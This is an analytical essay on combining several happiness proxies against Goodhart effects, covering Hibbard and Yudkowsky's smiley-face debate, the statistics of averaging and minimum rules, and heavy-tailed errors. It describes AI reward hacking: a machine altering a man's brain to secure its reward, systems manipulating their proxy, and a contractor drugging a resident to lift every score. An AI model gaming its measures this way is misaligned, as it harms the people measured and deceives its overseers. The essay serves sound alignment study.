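# Combining several measures of happiness to resist Goodhart effects

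## Happiness measures, Goodhart's law and the idea of combining them

Nobody can observe another person's happiness directly. Anyone who wants to raise it, whether a health ministry, an employer or an AI system, has to use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as a survey answer, a smile, a heart rate or a brain signal. Proxies describe people reasonably well but work less well as targets, because a hard search for actions that raise a score tends to find ones that do little for happiness. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. An obvious remedy is to combine several proxies, in the hope that an action that inflates one won't change the others.

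"Happiness" can refer to several things. Momentary pleasure is how good a person feels now. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, and wider well-being includes things like health, friendship and security. One can be high while another is low. For example, a new parent may rate their life very highly during a month of miserable nights.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

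Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal to build happiness proxies into a machine. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, argued that laws of the kind Isaac Asimov imagined for robots would always be ambiguous, and that designers should give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the trained recognizer into a far more capable machine as its source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced the machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard also wanted to reward the machine for predicted future happiness, and for quality-of-life measures such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing these measures to a single number, since a machine that maximized average happiness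 might learn behaviour that killed unhappy people. The proposal already combined several measures, in outline, and adding them moved its target from momentary pleasure towards wider well-being.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) singled out the passage in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he had circulated in draft two years earlier. He asked whether a network that had learned from examples what a smiling human looks like would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class. If it would, and if the machine had the powers Hibbard imagined, the galaxy might end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Yudkowsky also told a story, quite possibly apocryphal, about a US Army project. A neural network learned to separate photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest and passed its makers' tests, but did no better than chance when the Army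 tried it. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny days instead of tanks from forest.

Hibbard (2006), in the mailing-list post *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build recognizers more accurate than any human, and a molecular smiley would not fool them. He added that he had already revised the idea in 2004 so that the recognizers never stop learning and are guided by the agreement of the people they currently recognize. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, restated the main point, arguing that the scenario requires a machine that is clever enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a face.

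Yudkowsky (2006), replying on the list a day after Hibbard's post, denied that the machine would be confused. He argued that even a galaxy-sized network could draw the boundary around "smile" in the same wrong place, and that the result would look foolish only when compared with what the programmers had in mind. A young machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it about them, and by the time it can make them, correction comes too late. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) includes a later restatement with more emphasis on how good the early results would look. The machine would make real people smile, and the method would seem to work.

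Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human face. But which one earns the reward depends on where training happened to draw the line, and more intelligence doesn't move that line. Using several measures does complicate Yudkowsky's picture somewhat, because a molecular smiley has no voice or posture. It scores nothing if the rule requires signals from face, voice and posture together, but if the rule adds them up without limit, enough smileys can still get the highest total.

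By 2008 Hibbard had changed his target to long-term life satisfaction. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, called the smiley-face argument moot but acknowledged a different error, which was that the machine would maximize its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) illustrates the problem with a machine that earns rewards by helping a man and then operates on his brain so that the rewards arrive whether it helps or not. Hibbard proposed taking the values from people as they are when the machine starts to act. A simulated copy of the present-day person explores each possible future and rates it between 0 and 1, so the machine gains nothing by altering the person later.

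This concession matters more than the smileys do to anyone hoping to combine measures, because altering the man is a single action that raises every proxy at once. He really smiles, sounds cheerful and says he is satisfied.

### Four families of proxy

Most measures of happiness are of four types. The first is self-report. A survey might ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, or how pleasant the last hour was. Self-report comes closest to the person's own view, but the answers shift with passing moods and with the wording and order of the questions. Monitoring one's happiness may also change it.

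Behavioural measures of happiness include smiles, laughter, tone of voice and the choices people make. Their weakness is that people also smile because the situation calls for it, as when serving customers. Hibbard's three channels are all behavioural, so a competent actor could fake all three.

Physiological proxies, such as heart rate or the sweat response of the skin, are harder to fake, but they are poor at separating pleasure from other kinds of arousal. For example, a person's heart may race both at a wedding and after a near-miss on the motorway. Neural signals include blood flow in brain regions involved in reward, which researchers record with a scanner. Activity in these regions can rise when a person expects something good as well as when they enjoy it, and more precise equipment would not by itself remove this ambiguity.

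Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and others who study reward distinguish wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but they rest on partly separate brain systems and can diverge. In addiction, the standard example, a person may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less and less. Among proxies for happiness, clicks, purchases and hours of use mostly follow wanting, while reports of present pleasure and some facial expressions are closer to liking. Someone who scrolls through videos until two in the morning and then calls the evening a waste scores high on the first kind of measure and low on the second, and both measurements may be correct. Two proxies may therefore disagree because one of them is noisy or because they accurately measure different things, and the right way to combine them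 depends on which is the case.

### Four ways a proxy breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimization. They describe four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first set out in a 2017 essay. In their basic model, the optimizer has access only to a metric M, not to the goal G, and selects the states of the world where M is at least c. Raising this threshold applies more optimization pressure.

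Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If M equals G plus a random error, then selecting for high M also selects for high error. For example, a charity might look for the most cheerful of a thousand villages by asking ten people in each how pleasant yesterday was. The village with the highest score is probably cheerful, but those ten people probably also had a lucky day, so a second survey would probably give a lower score. If the true differences and the errors both follow bell curves of equal width, and a village scores four points above average, the best guess is that its true level is two points above average.

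Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to mark the score down. These claims don't really conflict, because marking the score down gives the charity a realistic expectation, but the village it chose may still not be the best one.

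El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which increasing the metric further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and metric. Long tails, meaning that very large discrepancies are not so rare, favour the strong form.

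Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. One cause is a model that is too simple. Among people who spend up to ten hours a week with friends, pleasure might rise almost linearly with the hours, but a planner who extends the line to ninety hours is extrapolating far beyond the data. Another cause is that the world itself works differently at the extreme. More laughter generally goes with more amusement, but the person who laughs most in a large city may well have pseudobulbar affect, a neurological condition that causes bouts of laughter without amusement. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

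Causal Goodhart appears only when someone intervenes, as opposed to choosing among things as they already are. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three routes:

- The optimizer sets the metric itself, like a photo filter that turns up the corners of everyone's mouth.
- It acts on a link between goal and metric. If pleasure makes people talkative, and a microphone counts their words, then an order to keep talking raises the count and leaves pleasure alone.
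- It acts on a common cause of both. Sunshine may lift mood and time spent outdoors alike. A company that moves its whole staff somewhere sunny may well cheer them up, but the remaining differences in time outdoors will no longer reveal much about who is enjoying life.

The third route can do real good while making the proxy less useful afterwards. The boundary between causal and regressional Goodhart is also loose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart and predicts that the two will look alike in its experiments. Its example is answer length. If informative answers are both long and good, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

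Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. Suppose a ministry pays clinics according to how happy their patients say they are. A clinic director can raise the score by treating people better, or by turning away depressed patients and handing out the questionnaire just after good news. Manheim and Garrabrant include two patterns in this category. In Campbell's law, agents who know which metric the regulator will use arrange things so that selection on it serves their goals. In the cobra effect, the regulator's own incentive creates the problem, as in the (perhaps legendary) story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term a little differently, for cases in which the trained system itself manipulates the proxy, and in 2022 its authors thought their models were too weak to do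 this. This usage fits a machine of Hibbard's kind, in which the optimizer is also the adversary.

The forum essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes parts of the scheme. It accepts "adversarial" as a good category but finds it much broader than the other three, and tentatively begins to divide it into narrower types. These include a reward whose highest point is in the wrong place, a reward that gives bad guidance on the way to the right place, and an agent that corrupts the information its principal receives. The essay also objects that regressional Goodhart is not what Goodhart meant. Taller people are better at basketball on average, and if that remains true among the very tall, height is as good a measure for them as for everyone else, though still an imperfect one. The essay would reserve Goodhart's name for failures beyond this irreducible error. David Manheim replied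 that his later work already admits that the adversarial class was the least clear of the four, and that failures among several agents are fundamentally single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

The critic seems to have the stronger historical argument, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match the original discussions. The dispute matters for the case for combining measures. Extra measures help most clearly with random noise, so if regressional error falls outside Goodhart's law, the surest benefit of combining proxies is not protection against Goodhart effects.

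### Why unlike measures might help

Manheim and Garrabrant use a single metric throughout and say in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics. Several metrics might still do better than one, for two reasons.

The first is coverage. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true value depends on many features of the world and the proxy on only some of them. Suppose a world's value is its happiness x plus its beauty y, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If we start with 3 of each, a total of 6, and maximize only happiness because beauty is hard to measure, happiness rises to about 4.25 but beauty falls to zero, so total value falls to about 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that when every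 feature uses up resources, fully optimizing the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level.

Neth cautions that this does not always make things worse. When both values start at 2, the same policy of pursuing only one of them raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Still, the model gives a clear reason to measure whatever one would hate to lose. That reason also applies within happiness if a programme that counts only momentary pleasure can increase it in ways that harm health or friendship. Measuring more things does not fix a bad measure, so adding a beauty score helps only if the score tracks beauty.

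The second reason to combine measures is cross-checking. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observed that validation is typically convergent, meaning that researchers trust a measure of a trait when an independent procedure gives the same answer. Two similar questionnaires do not provide this confirmation, because someone who ticks high numbers out of habit will tick them on both, and the agreement will reflect the method of measurement as much as the trait.

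Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring several traits, each by several different methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. Suppose researchers measure cheerfulness and ambition, each by questionnaire and by friends' ratings. The two measures of cheerfulness should agree with each other, and more closely than the two questionnaires do. If the two questionnaires correlate at 0.6 and the two measures of cheerfulness at only 0.3, the questionnaire scores reflect the method more than they reflect cheerfulness.

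The same argument applies to happiness measures, whose errors can be shared or separate. Shared error moves all the proxies the same way, so combining them doesn't remove it. Separate error affects only one proxy, so the others can expose it. Choosing proxies from different families relies on their errors being mostly separate. For example, politeness can make people smile but probably doesn't change their heart rate, while climbing stairs raises their heart rate but probably doesn't make them smile. In practice, separating trait from method has proved awkward. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent revision of the framework, lists as problems statistical models that fail to converge on a solution, blurred lines between trait and method, and a lack of consensus on which model to fit.

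A more serious limit is that Campbell and Fiske were validating tests in a setting where nobody was looking for ways to raise the scores. Two proxies with separate errors in an ordinary population may develop a shared error once somebody starts looking. Donald Campbell recognized this danger in Campbell's law, which describes how indicators that guide decisions become corrupted.

Combining measures still requires a rule for turning several scores into one decision, and the choice of rule matters a good deal. Suppose option A scores 9 out of 10 on self-report, 8 on smiling and 2 on a bodily measure of calm, while option B scores 6 on each.

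- An average prefers A, by 6.3 to 6, because high scores make up for the low one.
- The minimum rule judges an option by its lowest proxy and prefers B, by 6 to 2.
- A penalty for disagreement subtracts something for the spread between proxies; if it takes off half the gap between highest and lowest, A drops to about 2.8 and B stays at 6.
- Sufficiency cut-offs ask only whether each proxy clears a set level, say 5, and give no credit for anything above it, so B passes on all three and A on two.
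- Deferral treats the wide gap in A's scores as a reason to stop, or to hand the decision to a human, instead of acting on any total.

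## The statistics of combining imperfect measures

Suppose a city's leisure service wants to find the evening out that gives residents the most pleasure. It has tried 1,000 kinds of evening, from pub quizzes to open-air concerts, each on its own group of volunteers. For every evening it has four proxies for the target, momentary pleasure: a questionnaire, a camera that counts smiles, a microphone that counts laughs, and wristbands that record the pulse. The service does nothing to change the volunteers and picks the evening with the best score from its records. Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects can still mislead it.

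### Shared and separate error

On a common scale, each proxy's score is the target plus an error shared by all the proxies plus a separate error of its own. An unusually jolly group at the pub quiz might cause a shared error, because every proxy would score too high for a typical resident. A television with a laugh track could cause a separate error, since only the microphone picks it up. A questionnaire that adds half a point to every evening doesn't change how the evenings rank. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this model for panels of AI judges that score a language model's answers, and the algebra is the same for smiles and questionnaires.

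Let each of J proxies have error variance s², and let any two errors correlate at r. The variance of their sum contains J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of rs². Averaging divides the sum by J and its variance by J², so the error variance of the average is

v = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J).

When r is not negative, this is the same as rs² + (1 − r)s²/J. The first term is the shared error, which averaging does not reduce, and the second is the separate error, which shrinks as J grows. Dividing s² by v gives the effective number of proxies, J/(1 + (J − 1)r), which is the number of independent proxies that would do equally well. Four proxies with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2. Four proxies with r = 0.25 are equivalent to about 2.3, so a few proxies that err in different ways are better than many that err alike.

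These formulas assume equally good proxies. Suppose the questionnaire has error variance 1, the pulse reading has error variance 4, and their errors are uncorrelated. Their plain average has variance 1.25, which is higher than the questionnaire's alone. Giving the questionnaire a weight of 0.8 and the pulse reading 0.2 lowers the variance to 0.8. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) describes a similar problem at Netflix, where clicks respond more to product changes than plays do but matter less to the company. In simulated decisions about which changes to launch, a blend of the main measure and its proxy gave better returns than either alone, although the main measure caught up as the experiments grew. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, likewise recommends judging basketball players by a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience rather than by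 height alone, but considers this a partial solution unless someone also understands what causes basketball ability.

### Searching for the best score

The option with the highest score can have a large error even when the error variance is small, because choosing the highest score favours options whose errors raised their scores. Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal curve with variance v. They prove that the winner's score then exceeds its true level by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset, where K is the number of options and log is the natural logarithm.

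The proof uses the fact that, for any positive λ, the average largest error is at most 1/λ times the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × largest error). That exponential is no larger than the sum of the K exponentials for the individual options, each of which averages at most e^(λ²v/2). The average largest error is therefore at most (log K)/λ + λv/2, and minimizing this over λ gives the bound.

The table shows the results for K = 1,000 and s² = 1. The values in the last column also depend on the assumptions that true levels and errors are normally distributed and that true levels have variance 1.

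| Proxies averaged | Error variance v | Effective number | Bound on overstatement | Winner's expected true level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Four, r = 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Four, r = 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Endlessly many, r = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With a perfect proxy, the service would pick an evening with a true level of about 3.2. Going from one proxy to four with r = 0.5 closes roughly a quarter of the gap to that level, while four independent proxies close nearly two thirds of it. With one proxy, the expected overstatement in this example is about 2.3, well below the bound of 3.7. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the service loses by not picking the truly best evening. That bound is twice as large, at 7.4 for one proxy, and even looser, since the actual loss is a little under 1.

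The bound on overstatement depends on K only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the number of options increases. With one proxy, going from 1,000 options to a million raises the bound from 3.7 to 5.3. Halving the error variance exactly offsets squaring the number of options. Infinitely many proxies with r = 0.5 would therefore let the service search a million evenings with the same bound that one proxy gives for a thousand, and four independent proxies would let it search a trillion.

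Companies that run online experiments call the regressional effect the winner's curse. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) note that the bias grows with the noise and with the strictness of the selection, and they also use Bayes' rule to mark scores down. Marking scores down could change which evening wins if some groups of volunteers were much smaller than others, because smaller groups have noisier scores, which need larger markdowns.

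The bound can also cover a service that chooses each new evening based on earlier scores, as long as the new errors still average zero and spread no more widely than before. A service that tries more evenings with a television because they score well breaks this condition.

### The minimum rule

If the four proxies are averaged, enough canned laughter can give a dull evening the highest score. Taking the minimum prevents this, because an evening's score is then the target plus the shared error plus the lowest of the four separate errors. A laugh track raises the score only if the microphone gave the lowest reading, and then only as far as the next-lowest reading. But the minimum still includes all of the shared error, so if all four readings for the pub quiz are two points too high, their minimum is too.

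The minimum rule handles ordinary noise worse than an average does, because it keeps only the lowest of the four readings. If the four errors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, their average has variance 0.25 and their minimum has variance of about 0.49. In Afrin and Shihab's test with five AI judges, however, the two rules chose answers of about the same quality.

The minimum rule also needs a common scale, because a satisfaction score of 7 can't be meaningfully compared with a pulse of 62. One solution is to express each proxy in standard deviations from its average in some reference group, but the choice of group then affects which proxy is lowest. If the group includes both teenagers who laugh often and pensioners who laugh rarely, laughter varies a lot, so a given shortfall in laughs is small in standard deviations. Among pensioners alone, the same shortfall might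 be large enough to rule out an evening.

Even on a common scale, the noisiest proxy tends to determine the minimum. Suppose an evening's true score is 7 and the service rejects any evening whose minimum is below 4. If the pulse reading has an error with a standard deviation of 3, it will cause the service to wrongly reject the evening about 16% of the time. A questionnaire with a standard deviation of 0.5 would almost never do so. The service would then choose mostly among evenings when the wristbands happened to work well, and adding another poor proxy would make this worse.

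### When large errors are not so rare

The search bound relies on very large errors being very rare. With normal errors, going from 1,000 options to a million raises the largest error by about half. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number, so extreme errors are much more common. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that the typical largest of K draws from a power law grows like K^(1/α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 3, going from 1,000 options to a million makes the largest error ten times as big. Some distributions fall between the normal and the power law. If the chance of exceeding x falls roughly like e^(−x^θ), *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the largest value grows at most like (log K)^(1/θ).

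*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the distribution of errors affects the winning option's true level as more options are searched, when the target has a highest and a lowest possible value and the error is independent of it. With normal errors, the winner's true level keeps rising towards the best possible level. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each extra point, it levels off above the average. With power-law errors, it eventually returns to the average of all the options, which is no better than picking at random.

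The reason is that the distribution of errors determines how much an extreme score reveals about the target. Suppose an evening scores 100 points more than usual. If errors are normal, an error of 100 is vastly rarer than one of 99, so the score is strong evidence that the target contributed as much as it could. Under a power law, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score reveals almost nothing about the target. For Laplace errors, the ratio between the probabilities of errors one point apart is the same at 100 as at 10, so the benefit stops growing but doesn't disappear.

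El-Mhamdi and Hoang had proved similar results for particular distributions. They found that when the target also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the target's tail is heavier, very high scores mostly come from evenings that really are exceptional. For errors with heavier tails than a normal curve, they suggest a rough limit on how selective one should be. If proxy and target correlate at 0.9, the limit is about the top half of the options. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which is hard to imagine for any measure of happiness. Averaging four proxies that each correlate at 0.9 with the target, and whose errors correlate at 0.5, would move the limit to about the top 38%. The rule is somewhat pessimistic, since selecting beyond the limit may stop helping without undoing earlier gains.

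These results mostly assume that error and target are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When both are normally distributed and the target varies more than the error, dependence changes how much the target gains from a higher score, but the target still rises without limit as the score rises. They call this case benign because the target keeps improving even though the correlation between score and target among the top scorers goes to zero. In another example, the largest errors occur where the target is lowest, so harder selection drives the target towards its minimum. In a more extreme example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the target has no minimum and falls without limit.

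Such a pattern can do harm even without heavy tails. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider options that are either right or wrong, with normally distributed scores for each kind. Suppose good evenings score two points more than duds on average, but the duds' scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. In a small search a good evening usually wins. In a large enough search the winner is nearly always a dud, because the wider spread produces the most extreme scores. The crossover comes at roughly

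n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)],

or about 3,000 evenings here. Extra proxies can help a lot with this problem. If the spread within each kind is all measurement error, the effective number of proxies multiplies the exponent, so four proxies with r = 0.5 move the crossover to about 360,000 evenings, and four independent ones to about 80 trillion. The duds still win eventually, because averaging narrows both spreads in the same proportion.

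Averaging helps much less when errors follow a power law. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, usually only one of them is extreme. Suppose each proxy's separate error has one chance in a thousand of exceeding 10 points, and errors twice as large are eight times rarer. The average error of four proxies exceeds 10 mainly when one error exceeds 40, which happens about once in 16,000 evenings. The minimum exceeds 10 only when all four errors exceed 10 at once, which happens once in a trillion evenings. Taking the minimum is far better than averaging at stopping rare, huge and separate errors, but worse against ordinary noise.

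A simpler protection is to cap each proxy before averaging. If every proxy runs from 0 to 10, canned laughter that inflates one of four proxies can raise their average by at most 2.5 points. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe they describe, in which a trained AI system earns an enormous score without becoming more useful. Where the cap goes matters, though, because picking the top-scoring option depends only on the ranking, as Gui and colleagues show. Squeezing the finished average onto a shorter scale without creating ties therefore doesn't change the winner. Neither the minimum rule nor capping removes a heavy-tailed error that all the proxies share.

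It would help to know in advance how heavy the tails are, but a small trial can't show this. A flaw found only in the top-scoring 0.1% of evenings has less than a 10% chance of affecting the winner among 100 evenings, but a 63% chance among 1,000. Maier, Maier and David (2025) review the tail results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* and conclude that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the error's tail or locate the point where optimization starts to do harm. They consider harm a plausible default and argue for a limit on optimization.

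Their argument that the breaking point is unknown is convincing for happiness, because nobody has true values to check a score against. The claim about the default is weaker, because an unknown tail may not be heavy. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open reward models, which predict human ratings, were mostly consistent with light tails. Even so, a proxy's past record is a poor guide to how it will perform in a much larger search. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe combining several proxies as a promising way to weaken Goodhart's law, but leave open which rule to use. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can determine the size of the proxies' shared error from their scores alone, so the scores are not enough to choose a rule.

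### How much information a safe proxy needs

The leisure service chooses from a list, but a far more capable optimizer could bring about outcomes that nobody has ever tried. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) count how many bits of information about what people want a proxy for such an optimizer must contain. In their model, a designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes, and the optimizer then learns how the world works and takes the action it expects to score highest on the proxy.

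Marklund and colleagues compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen score. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second would rearrange the world into something people almost certainly don't want. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance of these two robots.

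A simplified version of their proof shows why so many bits are needed. Suppose that only one outcome in a million is acceptable and only one in a million will be attainable, but the designer can't know which. We can sort all outcomes into a million groups, exactly one of which will be attainable. The optimizer takes the top-scoring outcome in that group, so the proxy has to rank an acceptable outcome first in many of the groups. Doing this in even half of them takes about 9 bits per group, or 9 million bits in total. An answer on a scale from 0 to 10 carries at most about 3.5 bits, so the designer would need at least 2.6 million answers.

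In the general theorem, a proxy needs at least as much information as the product of two factors. The first grows with the difficulty of identifying an acceptable outcome, and the second is 1 divided by the highest chance that a capable optimizer could attain any particular outcome. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI system that maintains an energy company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

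Adding a few proxies barely changes this. Four proxies of the same size contain at most four times as many bits as one, and fewer if they overlap. That would be enough if the designer had only a third of the bits needed, but Marklund and colleagues have much larger shortfalls in mind.

However, the theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so that learning that people enjoy one concert reveals nothing about a second. Happiness measures are useful because similar outcomes do tend to have similar values. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, which could in principle greatly reduce the number of bits required. In the simplified example, the number would fall from 9 million to about 9 if a capable optimizer could always reach some outcome in a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that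 generalization won't help much, but they assume that similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. This seems too strong, because a broad group is normally easier to reach than any one outcome in it. The theorems also cover only proxies fixed in advance, and Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn about people's preferences as one way to avoid this problem.

Limited optimization can still do good with very little information. In a third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, Marklund and colleagues consider an optimizer that starts from the best actions available to someone who knows nothing about the world or about what people want. Its objective rewards raising the proxy score and penalizes moving away from this starting point. If some of these starting actions are really better than others, then for any information budget, however small, some proxy and some amount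 of optimization pressure will improve on the starting point.

The reason is that a small step towards higher scores raises the target whenever the scores and the target are positively correlated among the starting actions. In the table's example, averaging four proxies with r = 0.5 raises the correlation with the target from 0.71 to 0.78, so each small step raises the target more. But the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist. It doesn't show how to tell from the scores when to stop.

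## When the optimizer can act on the person being measured

The leisure service chose among evenings and did nothing to change its volunteers. Suppose instead that a care home pays a contractor to keep one resident, a retired postman, happy. The target is still momentary pleasure, and the fee depends on four proxies: a questionnaire, a camera that counts smiles, a wristband that records how calm his pulse is, and a brain scan. The contractor, which may be a company or an AI system, can act directly on the postman as well as provide things for him.

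A causal chain leads from the world to the fee. An event, such as a visit from his daughter, reaches the postman's brain through his senses, and if he enjoys it, his brain enters a state of pleasure. That state affects what he writes on the questionnaire, whether he smiles, how his heart beats and the blood flow that the scanner images. Instruments turn these signs into four numbers, and a rule turns the numbers into a fee. The four proxies share the chain up to the pleasure and separate only after it. The scan is closer to the pleasure than the questionnaire is, but it is still only a sign of it.

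The contractor can raise the fee in three ways:

- It can improve the postman's life, for instance by arranging more visits. His pleasure and all four signs then rise by the ordinary route.
- It can tamper with one proxy, for instance by handing him the questionnaire just after a compliment.
- It can take a common-cause action, meaning one action on the postman that raises all four proxies at once. A pill in his tea might do this.

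Manheim and Garrabrant give an example of causal Goodhart that happens to involve two measures. A teacher whose pupils sit two correlated tests trains them in test-taking generally. This raises both scores, so the second test offers no protection.

The causal and adversarial variants differ in motive. A well-meaning manager who orders the pill because the numbers rose last time produces a causal Goodhart effect, and a contractor who wants the fee and doesn't care about the postman produces an adversarial one. But the result can be the same. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) tells a story much like the one about the cobras, in which residents of Hanoi farmed rats after French officials put a bounty on the tails. The farmers intended to game the bounty, but John and colleagues argue that intent isn't necessary, because a process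 that reinforces whatever raises the proxy can have the same effect. An AI system that tried small changes to the postman's day and repeated the ones that raised his happiness scores could end up giving him the pill without any notion of cheating.

### What each action costs

Suppose the optimizer needs 10 units of resources to improve a person's life enough to raise all four proxies by one point. Tampering takes 1 unit per point on the questionnaire and 5 per point on each of the other three. The pill takes 2 units to raise all four by one point. The table gives the resources needed to raise the combined score by one point.

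| Action | Under an average | Under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Better life | 10 | 10 |
| Tampering | 4 | 16 |
| Common-cause action | 2 | 2 |

Under an average, the contractor can tamper with the questionnaire alone. Raising one of the four proxies by four units raises the average by one, so tampering costs 4, which is less than improving the person's life would cost. Under the minimum rule, the contractor has to tamper with every proxy, which costs 1 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 16, so improving the person's life is cheaper. The pill costs 2 under either rule, which is less than either tampering or improving the person's life.

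With the right weights, an average can resist tampering as well as the minimum rule does. If the questionnaire has a weight of 1/16 and the others 5/16 each, raising the score by one unit costs 16 whichever proxy the contractor tampers with. This fits a general result from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018). *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* studies people who can put effort into real improvement or into gaming an evaluation, and shows that if any reasonable rule can induce the desired effort, a simple linear rule can too. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes these rules as monotone, which roughly means that a higher reading never lowers the score. The advantage of the minimum rule is that the home can set it up without knowing the tampering costs.

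The pill produces the same four readings as a better life, so any rule that uses only those readings must reward both equally, whatever weights it uses. A fifth proxy of the same kind would increase the effort needed for tampering, perhaps from 16 to 21, but if the pill raises that proxy too, the effort needed to use the pill stays at 2.

These numbers are invented, and fixed costs per unit are a simplification. If better technology halved every tampering cost, the total would fall to 8, and tampering would be cheaper than improving the postman's life even under the minimum rule. The minimum rule also works badly for quiet pleasures. If afternoons in the garden cost 4 and raise every measure except smiles, they earn the contractor nothing on their own. By spending another 5 on coaching the postman to smile, the contractor earns a full unit for 9, and the postman fakes a smile while actually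 enjoying the garden.

### Is the pill simply happiness?

If the postman says he feels good, smiles, has a calm pulse and shows activity in the right parts of his brain, the pill may have made him happy, and the contractor may have found a cheap way to do its job.

The answer depends on where in the causal chain the action works. An upstream action works on the causes of pleasure. A pill could make the postman feel real pleasure, which would then produce the four signs as usual. A downstream action works between pleasure and its signs. A hypothetical implant could control his speech, his face, his heart and the blood flow in the scanned regions while he feels nothing. This happens naturally with a single proxy in pseudobulbar affect, where people laugh without being amused. We need to look at studies of drugs and brain stimulation to learn whether any real intervention moves all the proxies.

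Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well for the person living it. They should count the upstream pill as a success, and a cheap one at a fifth of the price. They might still have practical worries about the amount of pleasure, such as whether it lasts or whether the postman comes to crave the next dose more than he enjoys this one. They would have no reason to approve of the implant, because it produces no pleasure.

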